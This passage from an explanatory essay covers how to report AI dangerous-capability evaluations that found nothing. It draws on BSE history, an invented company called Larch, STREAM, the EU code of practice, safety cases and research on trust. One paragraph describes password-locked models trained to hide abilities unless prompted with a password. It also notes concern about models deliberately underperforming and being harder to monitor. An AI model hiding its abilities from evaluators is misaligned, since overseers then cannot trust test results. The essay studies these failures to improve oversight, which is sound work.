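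If Larch made the claim in a document offering shares, the 30% estimate would be the kind of particular fact that *Omnicare* requires investors to identify, but they would first have to learn of it, perhaps from a former employee. If Larch made the claim in an advertisement to universities, the FTC could ask what it was based on, and Larch would have to produce the tests.

The case is harder if Larch publishes the estimate on page 180 of the system card but puts only the reassuring sentence in its announcement. Courts usually read a statement in its context, and Larch would argue that the card was one click away. Bonta could answer that most people read only the announcement. SB 53 does not settle which of them is right.

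If Larch lost, it would pay at most $1 million for that sentence. The smallest company the penalty covers has revenue of $500 million a year, so it takes in $1 million in less than a day. Three more weeks of testing could easily have cost Larch more than the penalty.

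## How to report a search that found nothing

Larch, the invented AI company, could have avoided misleading its readers by adding a few sentences. A fair report of a null result tells people seven things:

1. Which danger the searchers looked for. "Harm" is too vague, but "brain tumours in adults who use mobile phones" is clear.
2. What they did and how hard they tried, including the number of cases or attempts, the time and the tools.
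3. The sensitivity of the search, even if it is only a rough estimate.
4. The upper bound on the harm, or a warning that there isn't one because no harm could have appeared yet.
5. What nobody examined.
6. What result would have counted as a sign of danger, and whether the searchers chose it before they started.
7. Which precautions the conclusion depends on.

Speakers rarely give the sensitivity, although listeners need it most. Without it, they have to trust the speaker or guess.

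The sixth item stops searchers from explaining away a bad result. If a developer sees its model's score before deciding what score would be worrying, it can always set the limit just above the model's score.

### Positive controls

The best way to measure the sensitivity of a search is to plant a known danger and see whether the searchers find it. Scientists call this a positive control. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus includes some samples known to contain it. If the test misses them, the laboratory can't rely on any negative results from that batch. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of guns to the X-ray screens that security staff watch.

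If the staff spot 45 of 50 false guns, their sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. If they spot 20 out of 20, we can be 95% confident, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that their sensitivity is at least 86%.

These figures apply only to dangers like the planted ones. British scientists surveying slaughterhouse cattle could have mixed in brains from cows that had died of BSE. Finding those would have shown that the laboratory could recognise advanced disease, but not that it could find early infections.

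For an AI test, the simplest positive control is to check that a person or a stronger model can complete the tasks. That could have exposed the misconfigured hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, which no model could have solved. It is harder to check whether testers can draw out an ability that a model isn't showing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Training these models on a few good examples of the task was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password.

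The method is less reliable when nobody can supply good examples, which is likely when testers are looking for abilities beyond those of human experts. An ability that a model hides for its own reasons might also be harder to bring out than one that researchers trained it to hide.

### Two statements rewritten

In May 1990 Donald Acheson said that everyone could eat British beef safely. Using only what the government knew at the time, he could have said:

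> "We do not know whether people can catch BSE. We think it unlikely, mainly because people have eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for about 250 years and do not seem to have caught it. But a cat has just died of a disease like BSE, and cats do not catch scrapie, so BSE may not behave as scrapie does. We know of no human cases, but this is very weak evidence that people are safe, because we began looking systematically only this month and the disease could take decades to appear. An unusual form of CJD, or a rise in the number of cases, would make us reconsider, and we will tell you if we see either. Meanwhile, slaughterhouses must remove the brain, spinal cord and some other organs from cattle over six months old. If BSE can infect people, your safety depends on slaughterhouses doing this properly every time, and some infection may still get through. I think the remaining risk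 is small."

This takes just over a minute to read aloud. It contains no upper bound because the surveillance could not have provided one. Some people would have stopped eating beef after hearing it, a reasonable choice for anyone unconvinced by the comparison with scrapie. Slaughterhouse workers would also have learned why the spinal cord mattered.

Larch wrote that its evaluations "found no evidence that the model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon". Suppose it had given its testers the three extra weeks and the version without refusals that they asked for, and the model had still failed all 40 tasks. Larch could then have written:

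> "We gave the model 40 written tasks that stand in for the hardest steps in making a known biological weapon. It had one attempt at each, with web search and biology software, and we used a version that does not refuse. It completed none. Biologists with doctorates completed 31, so the tasks are possible. We had decided beforehand to treat the model as dangerous if it completed three. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence) on similar tasks with similar effort. It does not cover people who try many times or retrain the model, and we did not test whether the model helps someone working in a laboratory. Our testers estimate a 60% chance that these tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. We have therefore kept our filters on, and our decision to release the model depends partly on them."

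The 7% is an upper bound on the success rate per attempt, and it comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. At that rate, someone who tried a task ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In Larch's original test, the model refused half the tasks, so only 20 attempts measured its ability, and the upper bound would have been about 14%.

Readers also need the 60%, because the 7% holds only if the tasks and tools were good enough. If a reader starts with a 20% probability of danger, a null result from a search with 60% sensitivity lowers it to about 9%.

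### The STREAM checklist

AI developers already have a checklist for much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. It incorporates comments from 23 experts in government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

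Under one criterion, a developer must explain which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack an expert's skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, and the developer would have to test further.

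Other criteria cover the model version, the active safeguards, how testers elicited its capabilities, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Developers must also state how long they had to interpret the results before release.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report gave an example question from a test, described the elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

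Leaving out a detail about a test can also mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no improvement. It had used a version in which the model picks one answer to each question. When SecureBio, the test's creator, ran a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder version when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But readers needed to know that the easier version might be unable to distinguish the two models.

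All three reports came out before STREAM did, so their scores do not show how developers have responded to it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges its uncertainty, but three of the five claims compared earlier were stated without any doubt.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping people make biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether companies that sign follow the code.

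A signatory must send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. For each relevant test, it must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and how it responded. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

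The code also requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could, and to try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They should have enough time to do this, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks. SecureBio had 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra, from receiving the model to delivering its final report. This does not show a breach, because the 20 days are not a fixed minimum and OpenAI's own testers may have had longer.

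The table compares what STREAM and the code require for each part of a fair report.

| Part of a fair report | STREAM | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Danger looked for | The likely attacker, the method and the ability | The risks identified and how they could arise |
| Method and effort | Questions, scoring, elicitation and number of runs | The same topics, plus random examples |
| Sensitivity | How strongly a low score counts against danger | No estimate, but a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation |
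| Upper bound | A measure of uncertainty for each score | An estimate of the risk, which may be in words |
| What nobody examined | Major limitations of each test | Uncertainties about how people will use the model |
| Result that would count as danger | Scores, and whether the developer chose them beforehand | Measurable levels of risk |
| Precautions | Safeguards switched on during the test | All safeguards and their limitations |

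Neither requires a developer to put a number on the probability that its tests would have found the danger.

The code normally requires tests by qualified outsiders as well. If a company searches early for outside testers and finds none, it may go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the code appeared can qualify as one if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So a lack of evidence of danger can be enough for an older model to count as safe. The exemption matters less for a company's most powerful new models, because a new model must score no more than trivially higher than the old one on relevant tests.

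Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies comply. The AI Office gets the full report, but companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary of its safety policy under the code and the framework that California's SB 53 requires.

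The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published test reports with the code's rule on elicitation. It records, for example, that Anthropic varied how much computation Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use in hacking tests. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but the AI Act still applies to models they sell in the EU.

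The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can now examine models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, far more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three campaign groups. They complain that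 the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims such as test results.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument that developers use in safety cases for AI. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

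Goemans, Buhl and colleagues drafted an inability argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In simplified form, it goes:

1. If the model could cause unacceptable harm by hacking, it would do so in one of the ways on this list.
2. To cause harm in any of those ways, it would have to be able to do tasks like these.
3. The testers gave it prompts and tools good enough to bring out that ability.
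4. It failed the tasks.
5. Therefore, it cannot cause unacceptable harm by hacking.

A developer that announces "we found no dangerous capability" has stated only the fourth step. The first three steps supply the premise that people usually leave out of an argument from ignorance, which is that evidence of the danger would have appeared if the danger were real. Writing these steps down lets a critic ask for the evidence behind each one. If the list omits a method that a hacker could use, the argument fails at the first step, even if the tests were perfect.

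An inability argument also needs a clear definition of unacceptable harm, which developers' policies seldom include. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure what companies promise, so a company could be more careful in practice. The standard is also demanding, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would score only 54%.

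Some developers now publish arguments detailed enough for outsiders to check. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to material Anthropic had not published. METR published both its original review, based on the report as first received, and an updated version, so readers can see its initial assessment.

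For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI can now use inability arguments only for abilities beyond helping to make a known weapon.

### Whether candour costs trust

An official in 1990 might have objected that the longer statement about beef would make people trust the government less. Lord Phillips expected openness to build trust, but he had no measurements to support this. Psychologists have since tested whether it does.

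*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including a field experiment on the BBC News website and a replication with a national sample. People read a short text with a figure about a subject such as unemployment, immigration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that Larch would lose less trust by writing "up to about 7%" than by writing that some uncertainty remains.

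But giving a range around an unemployment figure is only a mild admission of uncertainty. Acheson would have had to admit that the search for human cases could hardly have found any yet, which should make people much less confident that beef is safe. People who trust the reassurance less because the evidence for it is weak have understood the statement correctly. It matters more whether they also trust the speaker less.

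Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described its good or bad features. Their paper's title gives the main result: *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust in health authorities and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

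These results support Phillips's view, but they also show that the medicines officials who feared frightening parents had reason to worry, because candour about a real drawback can immediately put some people off a useful vaccine. The experiment measured reactions to a single message, so it cannot show whether the extra trust would last long enough to make up for this initial reluctance.

### Too much detail, or dangerous detail

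Another objection is that most people will not read a long account of a test, or will misunderstand it. Someone could easily mistake Larch's 7% for its best estimate of the risk. But the respondents in Cummings's questionnaire made good use of a few plain facts about the search. A short announcement can include such facts and leave the rest to the full report. Larch could write, "The model failed all 40 of our tests. These tests could have missed a real danger, so we have kept our safeguards on." That is about as short as Larch's original sentence, and a reader who stops there will not be misled about the search.

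A more serious objection is that some details could help an attacker. A full account of an AI test on biological weapons might include the answers, and criminals could start with the tricks that testers list as untried. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the published report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. They also show how to black out the name of the virus and the method in a test question while leaving enough for a reader to judge how hard the question is.

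This means trusting the independent body, which may depend on the developer for access. But developers rarely need to hide the facts that matter most for judging a null result. The number of attempts, the model version and the testers' estimate of the tests' sensitivity do not reveal how to build a weapon.

Developers also have a commercial reason to leave these facts out. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could encourage companies to obscure important information and outside assessors to soften their criticism. A weak test could bring similar coverage. If Larch publishes its testers' 60% estimate and a rival publishes none, Larch may look more careless, even if the rival's tests were much worse. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to publish an estimate.
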